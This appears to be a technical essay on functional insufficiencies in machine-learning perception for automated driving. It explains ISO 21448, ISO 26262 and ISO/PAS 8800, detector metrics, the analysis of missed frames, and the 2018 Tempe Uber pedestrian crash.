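# Functional insufficiencies in machine-learning perception for automated driving, and the use of intended-functionality descriptions to trace safety and data requirements

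## How a driving system can be unsafe without being broken

In road-vehicle safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or technical capabilities that can lead to dangerous behaviour even though no part has failed. The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) for vehicles that take over some or all of the driving. Functional insufficiencies matter most in perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. Perception software now relies heavily on machine learning, which derives its behaviour from example data, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. Such software makes mistakes at some rate even when all the hardware and code work as intended.

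How much a system's mistake matters depends partly on whether a person is also watching the road. ISO uses the standard scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a user must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but drives only under limited conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, but a Level 4 car may have no driver to do so.

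### From sensor to brake

A driving system works in stages. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software finds road users, lane markings and signs in this data. A tracker links detections over time, so that a box in one image and a slightly shifted box in the next are treated as one pedestrian walking at a certain speed. The planner predicts how the tracked objects will move and chooses a path and speed for the vehicle. The controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Real systems blur these stages, and some developers train one network to do several of them, but the division is good enough for tracing how an error in one stage affects the next. For example, if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planner cannot brake for that person.

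A pedestrian detector is a typical learned component. People draw a box around each pedestrian in a large collection of images and label each box with a class. Training then adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its output matches those boxes and labels as closely as possible. Given a new image, the trained network outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold.

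The general causes of such a detector's errors are known, even if an individual error is hard to explain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) separates two sources of error. The first is ambiguity in the image, which can occur when the object is far away, the light is poor or there is fog. The second is learning. The training images may have gaps, annotators may have drawn boxes badly or left them out, and training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. The network may also have learned a coincidental association, as did one system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The National Academies conclude that perception built this way "will never be perfect" and that the design of the whole system has to allow for its errors.

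### How engineers score a detector

To measure a detector, testers run it on labelled images that it did not encounter in training and compare its boxes with the human ones. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled box sufficiently; a common rule is that the shared area must make up at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A correct box is a true positive. A box with no pedestrian behind it is a false positive, and a pedestrian without a box is a false negative. Two ratios summarise the result:

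- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real pedestrians that the detector found.
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reported pedestrians that were real.

In an invented test set with 200 pedestrians, a detector reports 190 boxes, of which 180 are correct and 10 are false. It misses 20 people. Recall is 180/200, or 90%, and precision is 180/190, or about 95%. The engineers then lower the confidence threshold, and the detector reports 240 boxes and finds 192 of the 200 pedestrians. Recall rises to 96%, but 48 boxes are false, so precision drops to 80%. The network itself has not changed, and the engineers have only traded missed pedestrians for false detections.

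Missed and false detections can both hurt people. A car may hit a pedestrian that its system fails to detect. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, where the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

An average can also hide where the errors occur. Suppose that, at the original threshold, 20 of the 200 pedestrians in the test set stood against a low sun, and the detector found 8 of them and 172 of the other 180. Overall recall is still 90%, but it is 96% in ordinary light and 40% against the sun. A test set without low-sun images would have given a recall of 96% and would not have revealed the weakness. This pattern is to be expected from a learning method that performs best on what appears most often in its training data.

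### A broken camera and a low sun

ISO 26262, the older of the two main safety standards for vehicle electronics, deals with faults. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, uses the standard's definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, in hardware or in software. Examples are a cracked solder joint that makes the camera drop images and a programming error that feeds the detector an old image instead of the current one. In both cases the vehicle departs from what its developers intended, and engineers have proven ways to deal with that, such as self-tests, duplicate parts and code verification. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctioning behaviour.

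A car can fail to detect a pedestrian even when its camera works perfectly. For example, a car is driving west on a clear evening when a pedestrian steps onto the road with the sun low behind her. Light scatters in the lens, the exposure control darkens the rest of the picture, and her outline almost disappears. The camera produces the image that its optics and sensor should produce in that light. The network performs every multiplication correctly and computes a confidence of 0.2 for "pedestrian". Because this is below the threshold of 0.5, the car drives on. A workshop would find nothing to repair, and a new camera of the same type would produce the same picture.

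ISO 21448 addresses this second case. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, as opposed to faults. The causes ISO lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness when sensor input or surroundings vary. ISO notes that these are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

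The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it, so its measures do not address dangers that come from the intended functionality itself or from the limits of the technology. A detector that cannot see people against the sun poses such a danger. ISO grants that this could also be read as bad development, and therefore as a systematic fault, but the measures would still not address it. This reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the border between the two standards depend more on method than on the nature of the danger, since the same missed pedestrian can fall under either standard depending on whether the image was corrupt or merely difficult.

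The border affects what engineers examine. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how well a driver could control it. Together, these ratings give a safety integrity level from A to D or, for low risks, the label QM ("quality management"), which brings no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) analyses a case from a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a motorway-like road for the motorway next to it, the car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

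Under ISO 26262, the unintended activation is rated 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability, which gives QM, so the analysis could stop there. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Exposure plays no part in this first test. The case is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, assume that the remaining risk is too high, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does refute the inference they argue against, that a component rated QM needs no safety analysis of its perception.

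### Where a vehicle may drive, and what may happen there

The hands-off example depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions that developers specify for a driving system. ISO includes place, time and weather, as well as conditions of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the capability of its sensors. The National Academies give the example of a Level 4 system restricted to freeways, in daytime and good weather. The car can use satellite positioning to check that it is on a freeway, but it may need a camera and machine-learning software to check for daylight, fog and rain. In that case, the check meant to keep the vehicle within its ODD has its own error rate.

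"Daytime and good weather" is a natural way to define an ODD, but it includes driving towards a low sun. Developers can exclude this condition, for example by ruling out driving towards a sun below a certain height, but the car must then recognise the condition in time and respond safely. If they leave it in, perception must work despite the low sun.

An ODD is a set of conditions, and a scenario describes what happens under them. ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, shaped by actions, events and goals such as staying in lane. For example, an ODD might include city streets on clear evenings. In one scenario within that ODD, the car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h with the sun low ahead, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Even a modest ODD contains far more scenarios than anyone could write down.

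ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the work as reducing the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The low-sun crossing is unknown until an engineer thinks of it or a test car encounters it. Some scenarios will stay unknown for a long time because roads are what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of objects appear even inside the ODD.

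### Requirements and the links between them

Once engineers know that a low sun can make a pedestrian on a crossing hard to detect, someone must decide how the vehicle should handle it. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or one of its parts must achieve to keep risk acceptable. For example, a requirement might state that the vehicle shall not hit a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can use this requirement to work out how early perception must report the pedestrian. They can then use that timing to work out how well the detector must perform against a low sun and what images they need to train and test it.

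Traceability means that documented links connect these statements and that people can follow the links in both directions. A safety assessor can follow them down to check that every requirement on the vehicle is met at a lower level. An engineer who wonders why the test set must contain 500 evening images (an invented figure) can follow them up to the hazard those images address. After an accident, following the links up from the missed pedestrian should lead to the requirement that the detector violated, or to the place where a requirement was missing.

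In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and read the two side by side, but a trained detector has no such passage of code. According to the National Academies, data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. If this is right, requirements must be traced to the data as well as the model, or the trace will miss what determines the component's behaviour.

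### The document on artificial intelligence, and the state of the standards

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little detail on how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a form of publication short of a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. ISO considers detailed requirements on products or processes impossible because applications differ so much and the technology changes so fast. It concentrates instead on principles that each project can use to build its own argument that its AI components are safe. The document includes a lifecycle for datasets, and Abbaspour and colleagues stress that it calls for two-way links between each safety requirement on the AI and the corresponding data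 requirements.

However, ISO places hazard analysis and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and assigns them to the engineering of the whole vehicle under the other standards. The document therefore starts from safety requirements already derived for the system around the AI component, and it does not explain how to derive them. A separate clause covers the next step, refining the requirements that the AI system receives into more detailed requirements on the learned model.

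All three documents are under revision as of December 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one. A twelve-week ballot on drafts of the third edition, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. The draft still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong, so the low-sun camera problem would remain outside the standard's scope.

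The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still current, but a revision is under way. *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, gives the revision's start date as 14 October 2025. Study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The published scope has not changed so far.

ISO/PAS 8800 is due for the largest change. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a new series of full standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in its scope. The new series uses only the term "AI errors", so some of the vocabulary may change again.

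Engineers need more than new wording to decide what to do about the pedestrian in front of the sun. They first need to know what a functional insufficiency is, whether every miss by a detector counts as one, and whether it lies in the network, the data, the specification, or only in the behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. If ISO/PAS 8800 takes the requirements on the surrounding system as given, it is still unclear what a requirement on a detector or a dataset can be traced to.

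## What counts as a functional insufficiency

When a detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun, the weakness behind the mistake is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 only if it can contribute to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle or leave the system unable to deal with foreseeable carelessness by its user. A weakness that can do neither does not count, even if it causes poor test results.

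### The definitions

ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. Both definitions depend on a few other terms:

- An insufficiency of specification is a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or a failure to handle misuse, once one or more triggering conditions activate it.
- A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes in the same way. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, the limited range of a sensor and limited actuation.
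- A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates the system reaction.
- An output insufficiency is what results when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the pedestrian detector.
- Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the vehicle as a whole that can be a source of harm.

ISO has no separate entries for output insufficiency and hazardous behaviour. It explains output insufficiency in a note, and the meaning of hazardous behaviour has to be taken from the definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". This leaves a gap, because whether a shortcoming counts as a functional insufficiency depends on whether the resulting behaviour is hazardous. ISO lets each project decide that through its acceptance criteria, which can include physical limits.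 If one manufacturer treated needless braking as hazardous above 3 m/s² and another above 5 m/s² (invented figures), the same detector could have a functional insufficiency in the first manufacturer's car but not in the second's.

Direct misuse can be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. ISO calls misuse indirect when it does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control or makes an accident worse, as when a driver falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers.

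*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds of insufficiency as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The first description is slightly too narrow, since "possibly incomplete" also allows a specification that is complete but wrong. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the example of a specified braking level that is inadequate in a certain scenario. They also show that both kinds can occur in a single element. A detector has an insufficiency of specification if engineers choose a detection range that is too short for the ODD. It also has a performance insufficiency if it finds too few of the obstacles within that range.

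### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO's cause-and-effect model has two versions. In the vehicle-level version, engineers treat the car as one unit. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of the distance to the vehicle in front. Suppose its developers specified the distance for dry roads only. Rain is then the triggering condition, and it leads directly to the hazardous behaviour of driving too close for a wet road. Every component works as specified, so there is no faulty output inside the system.

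The element-level version has one more step, the output insufficiency. The low sun activates a weakness in the detector, which outputs no box for the pedestrian. This output insufficiency passes through the tracker and the planner and contributes, alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements, to the hazardous behaviour, here a failure to brake.

A hazard leads to harm only if the scenario contains conditions in which it can hurt someone, such as a person in the car's path, and nobody gains control of the situation in time. ISO treats both as contributing factors rather than sources of the harm.

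Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a condition in a scenario can be a triggering condition only if it affects the system's input. Low road friction can turn late braking into a collision, but it does not change the camera image, so it cannot trigger a missed detection. The colour of a pedestrian's coat does change the image, though it may not contribute to a particular missed detection. The pedestrian's presence both makes a missed detection possible and makes the failure to brake harmful.

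### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

An element's functional insufficiency is single-point if, when triggered, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. ISO notes that the system's architecture determines which type it is.

A calculation shows how much the architecture matters. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system. In one of their simplified examples, a car has three different sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor without a miss so far may still miss someone later, so the estimate adds one to the number of misses and two to the number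 of encounters. The probabilities of a miss are then p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

A car that uses voting would fail in about one encounter in 91,000, while a car that relied on the worst sensor alone would fail in one in 334. The same sensor's insufficiency is therefore multiple-point in the first car and single-point in the second.

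The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues justify this for a first analysis on the grounds that camera, lidar and radar use different physical principles. But one triggering condition can affect two sensors at once. Suppose spray from a lorry blinds both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000. This alone would make the car fail about nine times as often as the formula predicts. ISO's definition allows for this, since a single condition may activate several insufficiencies. An engineer who classifies an insufficiency as multiple-point therefore still has to check whether the other sensors fail in the same conditions.

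The classification can also differ between two kinds of mistake by the same sensor. If the car brakes whenever any one of the three sensors reports a pedestrian, all three must miss a person before the car fails to brake, so a sensor's misses indicate a multiple-point insufficiency. One false detection is enough to make the car brake unnecessarily, so false detections indicate a single-point insufficiency. Werling and colleagues consider two-out-of-three voting a good compromise because a single wrong sensor cannot cause either outcome.

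### Potential insufficiencies

ISO states in a note that functional insufficiencies lead, "by definition", to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to handle misuse. Until someone has established that a shortcoming can contribute to either outcome, engineers can call it a potential functional insufficiency. ISO also allows "potential" for triggering conditions, and the title of the part of ISO 21448 on finding such causes uses the word for both.

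The detector that found only 40% of pedestrians against a low sun therefore has a potential performance insufficiency. Engineers can drop the word "potential" once they have shown by analysis or test that these misses can cause the car not to brake when it should. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, follows this usage and treats its findings as results about one element of the system, because tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning come between the detector and any hazardous behaviour.

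Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) examined more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions on which a test vehicle left automated mode, that companies reported in California for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults such as broken parts and programming errors. Many of these cases are strictly only potential insufficiencies, because the safety driver took over before anyone could see what the car would have done. The companies' descriptions were also often ambiguous. Even so, the ratio is large enough to suggest that faults were the smaller problem in these vehicles.

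"Potential" does not mean "unknown". ISO states that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. If low sun can make the car drive into a pedestrian, the insufficiency exists before any engineer thinks of it. A list of established insufficiencies therefore includes only those that engineers have found so far.

### Hard cases

An emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO classifies this as a performance insufficiency, a category that includes low perception accuracy. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification rather than the sign alone, since the car passes thousands of signs without braking. However, this identifies the trigger only by its effect. Engineers still have to find out whether the cause was the sign's position on a bend, a reflection or something else before they can write a targeted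 test for it or exclude it from the ODD.

If an uncommon road sign is missing from the specification, ISO classifies this as an insufficiency of specification. If the specification lists the sign but the training set contains no picture of it, the network may fail on the same image in the same way, yet this looks like a performance insufficiency. Engineers cannot tell the two cases apart from the image and the output, so they have to consult the specification. Even that may not be enough, because ISO also counts requirements derived from the specification as specification, whatever the company calls them. If a requirement on the training data should have included the sign and did not, the insufficiency is again one of specification, but at a lower level.

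In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) consider a network that encounters an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard results. They write that an output insufficiency "may" lead to hazardous behaviour, so their use of the term could also cover the harmless misreading. Under ISO's stricter note, an output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to handle misuse.

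The two usages are easier to reconcile if one separates the network's weakness from any single misreading. Not recognising unfamiliar stop signs is a lasting property of the network, and ISO's definition concerns the *ability* of that property to contribute to hazardous behaviour. If the network could miss a similar sign elsewhere in the ODD and the car would then drive on, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, even though the car stopped this time. It would not be a functional insufficiency if every possible misreading led to a stop.

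Abrecht and colleagues also mention an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to fool a network, that makes the network miss a stop sign. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so it may not cover a patch that an attacker puts up to cause a crash. It does cover an ordinary sticker that happens to have the same effect, even though the network's weakness could be the same in both cases.

It is harder to decide whether a mislabelled training image, such as one of a pedestrian in a wheelchair labelled as a bicycle, counts as a functional insufficiency. The image is not in the car, and one wrong label among hundreds of thousands may have no noticeable effect. Abrecht and colleagues treat data problems as sources of functional insufficiencies, not as insufficiencies themselves. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) similarly places limitations in the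 training data one step before the insufficiency in the model. On this view, the wrong label matters if it helps to produce a network that fails to recognise wheelchair users and a car that reacts wrongly to them.

Whether a wrong label counts as a functional insufficiency also depends on why it is wrong, even though the resulting network could be identical in either case. If the labelling instructions defined wheelchair users as pedestrians, the annotator broke a rule, which resembles the systematic development errors that functional safety deals with. If the instructions omitted wheelchair users, a data requirement was incomplete, which suggests an insufficiency of specification.

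ISO's most detailed example involves a camera that monitors the driver of a Level 2 car. For harm to occur, three things must coincide: the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition makes the camera miss this, and another makes the car follow a wrong path. The camera's weakness counts as a functional insufficiency because it leaves the system unable to detect the misuse, even though it doesn't cause the wrong path. It is a single-point insufficiency because it leads directly to that inability. An insufficiency can therefore be single-point even if it can't cause harm on its own, as in this example, where harm also requires a second insufficiency and an inattentive driver.

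### Fault or insufficiency

The wheelchair example shows how closely an insufficiency can resemble a fault. ISO 21448 grew out of the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the revision showed that some equipment could violate safety goals without any failure, because its function did not serve its purpose in certain conditions. A working group then addressed these limitations separately. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, which raises the question of whether the distinction holds for a trained network.

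The distinction between a fault and an insufficiency is clear for a trained network's parameters. If a memory error in the car changes a parameter from its released value, that is a fault, and a checksum can reveal it. A checksum cannot detect an equally unhelpful value produced by training, because that value is part of the released network. Burton draws the line here, leaving hardware and software faults in the execution of the model to functional safety and treating weaknesses of the trained model as insufficiencies.

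However, the released file specifies only which calculation the car must perform, not what counts as a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 assumes complete safety requirements for each component, and raises the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the right output for every input, except in trivial applications. The definition of an AI model in ISO/PAS 8800 reflects this by covering models that make inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, find this criterion helpful for separating such systems from those that follow only predefined rules. Without a complete specification, engineers cannot always say whether a particular output deviates from what was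 intended.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects training data as an adequate substitute for a specification, although Burton writes that they take the place of a detailed one. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set contains only its own examples, which the network learns to reproduce as far as its design allows. The objection is convincing because, if the training data were the whole specification, a network could miss an unfamiliar pedestrian without violating it and would satisfy it by calling the wheelchair user a bicycle.

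ISO 26262's definition of an error, as quoted by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, is a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value", so it does not depend on a complete specification. For perception, engineers can compare the output with what was really on the road, so a missed pedestrian is an error whatever the specification said. Prediction and planning have no such ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima even write of "safety faults" that stem from insufficiencies, which shows how easily the terms "fault" and "insufficiency" are mixed.

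Werling and colleagues make the most practical objection to separating functional insufficiencies from faults. They imagine a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets this with certainty, and extensive tests will always find violations, so the ISO 26262 approach of resolving every error found never finishes. In their view, ISO 21448 deals with such limits, but because it doesn't treat them as faults, developers must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. They also dislike the name "safety of the intended functionality", since the system's intended behaviour is "certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian".

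ISO's description of intended behaviour answers that remark, because it covers what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and the technology. A developer who doesn't intend any particular miss may still knowingly release a detector that will miss some people. Werling and colleagues show that the separation causes problems for a system like theirs, but not that it is incoherent. They accept that it works up to Level 2, where the driver can compensate for many failures, and see the problems from Level 3 upwards. Their experience comes from a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

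Developers can also specify an error rate instead of perfect detection. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that engineers design learned components knowing that they will sometimes fail, and recommends different safety requirements depending on whether the function can be specified. Burton proposes guarantees that hold under stated assumptions and allow limited deviations, such as a maximum number of misclassifications in a row. An individual miss can then be within the specification. If the detector exceeds the limit, it deviates from the specification, which is the usual description of a malfunction. Yet nothing is broken, and the remedy may be more training data or another sensor. A better specification makes violations easier to identify, but does not restore the old distinction between faults and insufficiencies.

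The line between a fault and a functional insufficiency is uncertain even for ordinary sensor hardware. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause and assigns hardware degradation mainly to ISO 26262 and the effects of weather to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense falls under both standards. Miscalibration through ageing may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis. For example, if a camera has drifted by half a degree after five years and its specification permits a quarter of a degree, engineers can treat the drift as a fault. If the specification sets no limit, they may have to treat the drift as an insufficiency of specification.

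## Why a perception error has to be judged at the level of the vehicle

A camera that has drifted by half a degree misplaces a pedestrian 5 metres away by about 4 centimetres and a car 100 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. The drift hardly matters in a parking system, but on a motorway it could make the system place another car in the wrong lane, so nobody can tell from the camera alone whether the drift is dangerous. A trained detector's errors also have to be judged at the level of the vehicle, both because the same error can lead to hazardous behaviour in one vehicle and not in another, and because ISO 21448 ties a functional insufficiency to what the whole vehicle does. ISO also notes that the intended functionality is "defined at the vehicle level".

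If this is right, testing a detector on its own cannot establish that its weakness is a functional insufficiency, because the term is defined in relation to the vehicle. That definition is a choice of terminology, but the argument depends on the factual claim that the same error can have different effects. If nearly every missed pedestrian led to a failure to brake, whatever the car, engineers could judge safety from the detector's recall without examining the rest of the system.

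### One detector in two cars

Suppose a detector reliably finds pedestrians up to 30 metres away and none beyond that. The car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after a detection and then decelerates at 6 m/s². At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, it needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres to stop. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), it needs 9.7 + 31.5 = 41 metres. If each car detects a pedestrian standing in its lane at 30 metres, the slower car stops 7 metres short of her and the faster car hits her at about 42 km/h. The 30-metre limit is a performance insufficiency only in the faster car, even though both cars run the same network with the same weights and their detectors would get the same score on any test set.

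Setting d to 30 metres and solving for v gives 16.2 m/s, or about 58 km/h. Capping the faster car at that speed removes the insufficiency in this scenario without any retraining, but leaves no margin. ISO 21448 lists such functional restrictions among the measures for improving safety.

Whether a detector is good enough also depends on the road and on the rest of the car. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car at 50 km/h needs 31 metres to stop, and the detector that was good enough on a dry road no longer is. If the tracker waits another half second to confirm a detection before passing it on, the same car needs 29.96 metres on a dry road, which leaves a margin of only 4 centimetres.

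The example is simplified, because a real detector's recall falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at 30 metres, and real pedestrians move. If someone steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, both cars hit her even with a perfect detector, because even the slower one needs 23 metres to stop. The planner would have to prevent that collision, for example by slowing down beside parked vans.

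### How many missed frames a car can absorb

A detector's range is a fairly stable limit, but many of its errors come and go from one image to the next. ISO's cause-and-effect model has no concept for such intermittent errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add one with STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. Its central idea is the hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that together cause hazardous behaviour even though each would be harmless alone. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for example "at least 19 missed frames out of 150". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of hazardous vehicle behaviours, for example by stating how long the vehicle fails to brake.

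Their companion method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), finds these patterns by working backwards from the vehicle to the detector. In the worked example, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and stops 5 metres behind the vehicle after 15 seconds, or 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds. In an emergency, the car can brake at 8 m/s².

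Czarnecki and Kuwajima start with the behaviour of the car. They interrupt the braking in the model, let the car accelerate during the gap and calculate when even full braking can no longer prevent a collision. Interruptions that total less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision. Once they total 3.57 seconds, the crash can fall into the most severe injury class. Timing also matters. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s in one of their examples, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

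The next step is to find the planner inputs that would cause such an interruption. Computer scientists call the broadest condition that guarantees a given result its weakest precondition. Here that condition is simple, because the car stops braking at exactly the steps where the tracker reports no obstacle.

The last step, from the tracker to the detector, is harder because the tracker keeps an object in memory for a certain number of frames after the last detection, so some missed frames have no effect on the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the cautious approximation that the tracker may compensate for misses but never adds any, instead of listing every harmful sequence. Fewer than 19 missed frames among the 150 therefore cannot cause a collision in this scenario.

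Recall doesn't measure how a detector's misses are spread over time. In a hypothetical example, two detectors each miss 30 of 150 frames, so both have a recall of 80%, and each feeds a tracker that can bridge gaps of up to nine frames. The first detector misses every fifth frame, so the tracker bridges each gap and the car brakes normally. The second misses 30 frames in a row. The tracker covers the first nine, and the car then goes 21 frames without braking, which is long enough for a collision if the gap comes at a critical moment.

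Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their method in a detailed simulator on a complete driving system with a lidar detector. They adjusted the model to this system, in which a normal stop takes at most 56 frames. The model predicted that the car could tolerate 16 consecutive missed frames, nine because of the tracker and seven because of its braking reserve. They then suppressed the detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each setting. The car never crashed after 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs after 24, and crashed in every run after 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because the model assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can during the gap, which the real software did not do.

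Four extra frames therefore separated a safe stop from a certain crash, and where that threshold fell depended on the speed, the brakes and the tracker. This is good evidence for the argument's factual claim, although it comes from artificial errors in one scenario and one driving system. How often a real detector misses 24 frames of the same vehicle is a separate question, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave to statistical testing. If it happens too often, they see three possible remedies, of which only the first requires changing the network: a better detector, later stages that tolerate more misses, or a narrower operational design domain.

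### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a timeline of the crash from the car's data.

The car, a converted Volvo, was travelling at 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 107 metres away. With the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, a car at that speed needs about 43 metres to stop. Range was not the problem. In the seconds that followed, the software changed its mind repeatedly about what she was and where she was going:

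| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
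| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. With no record of her movement, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new classification held for a moment, the software assigned her a goal typical of that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to follow the lane. It had no such goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one at all.

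The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not warn the operator at that point. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s². In that case, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

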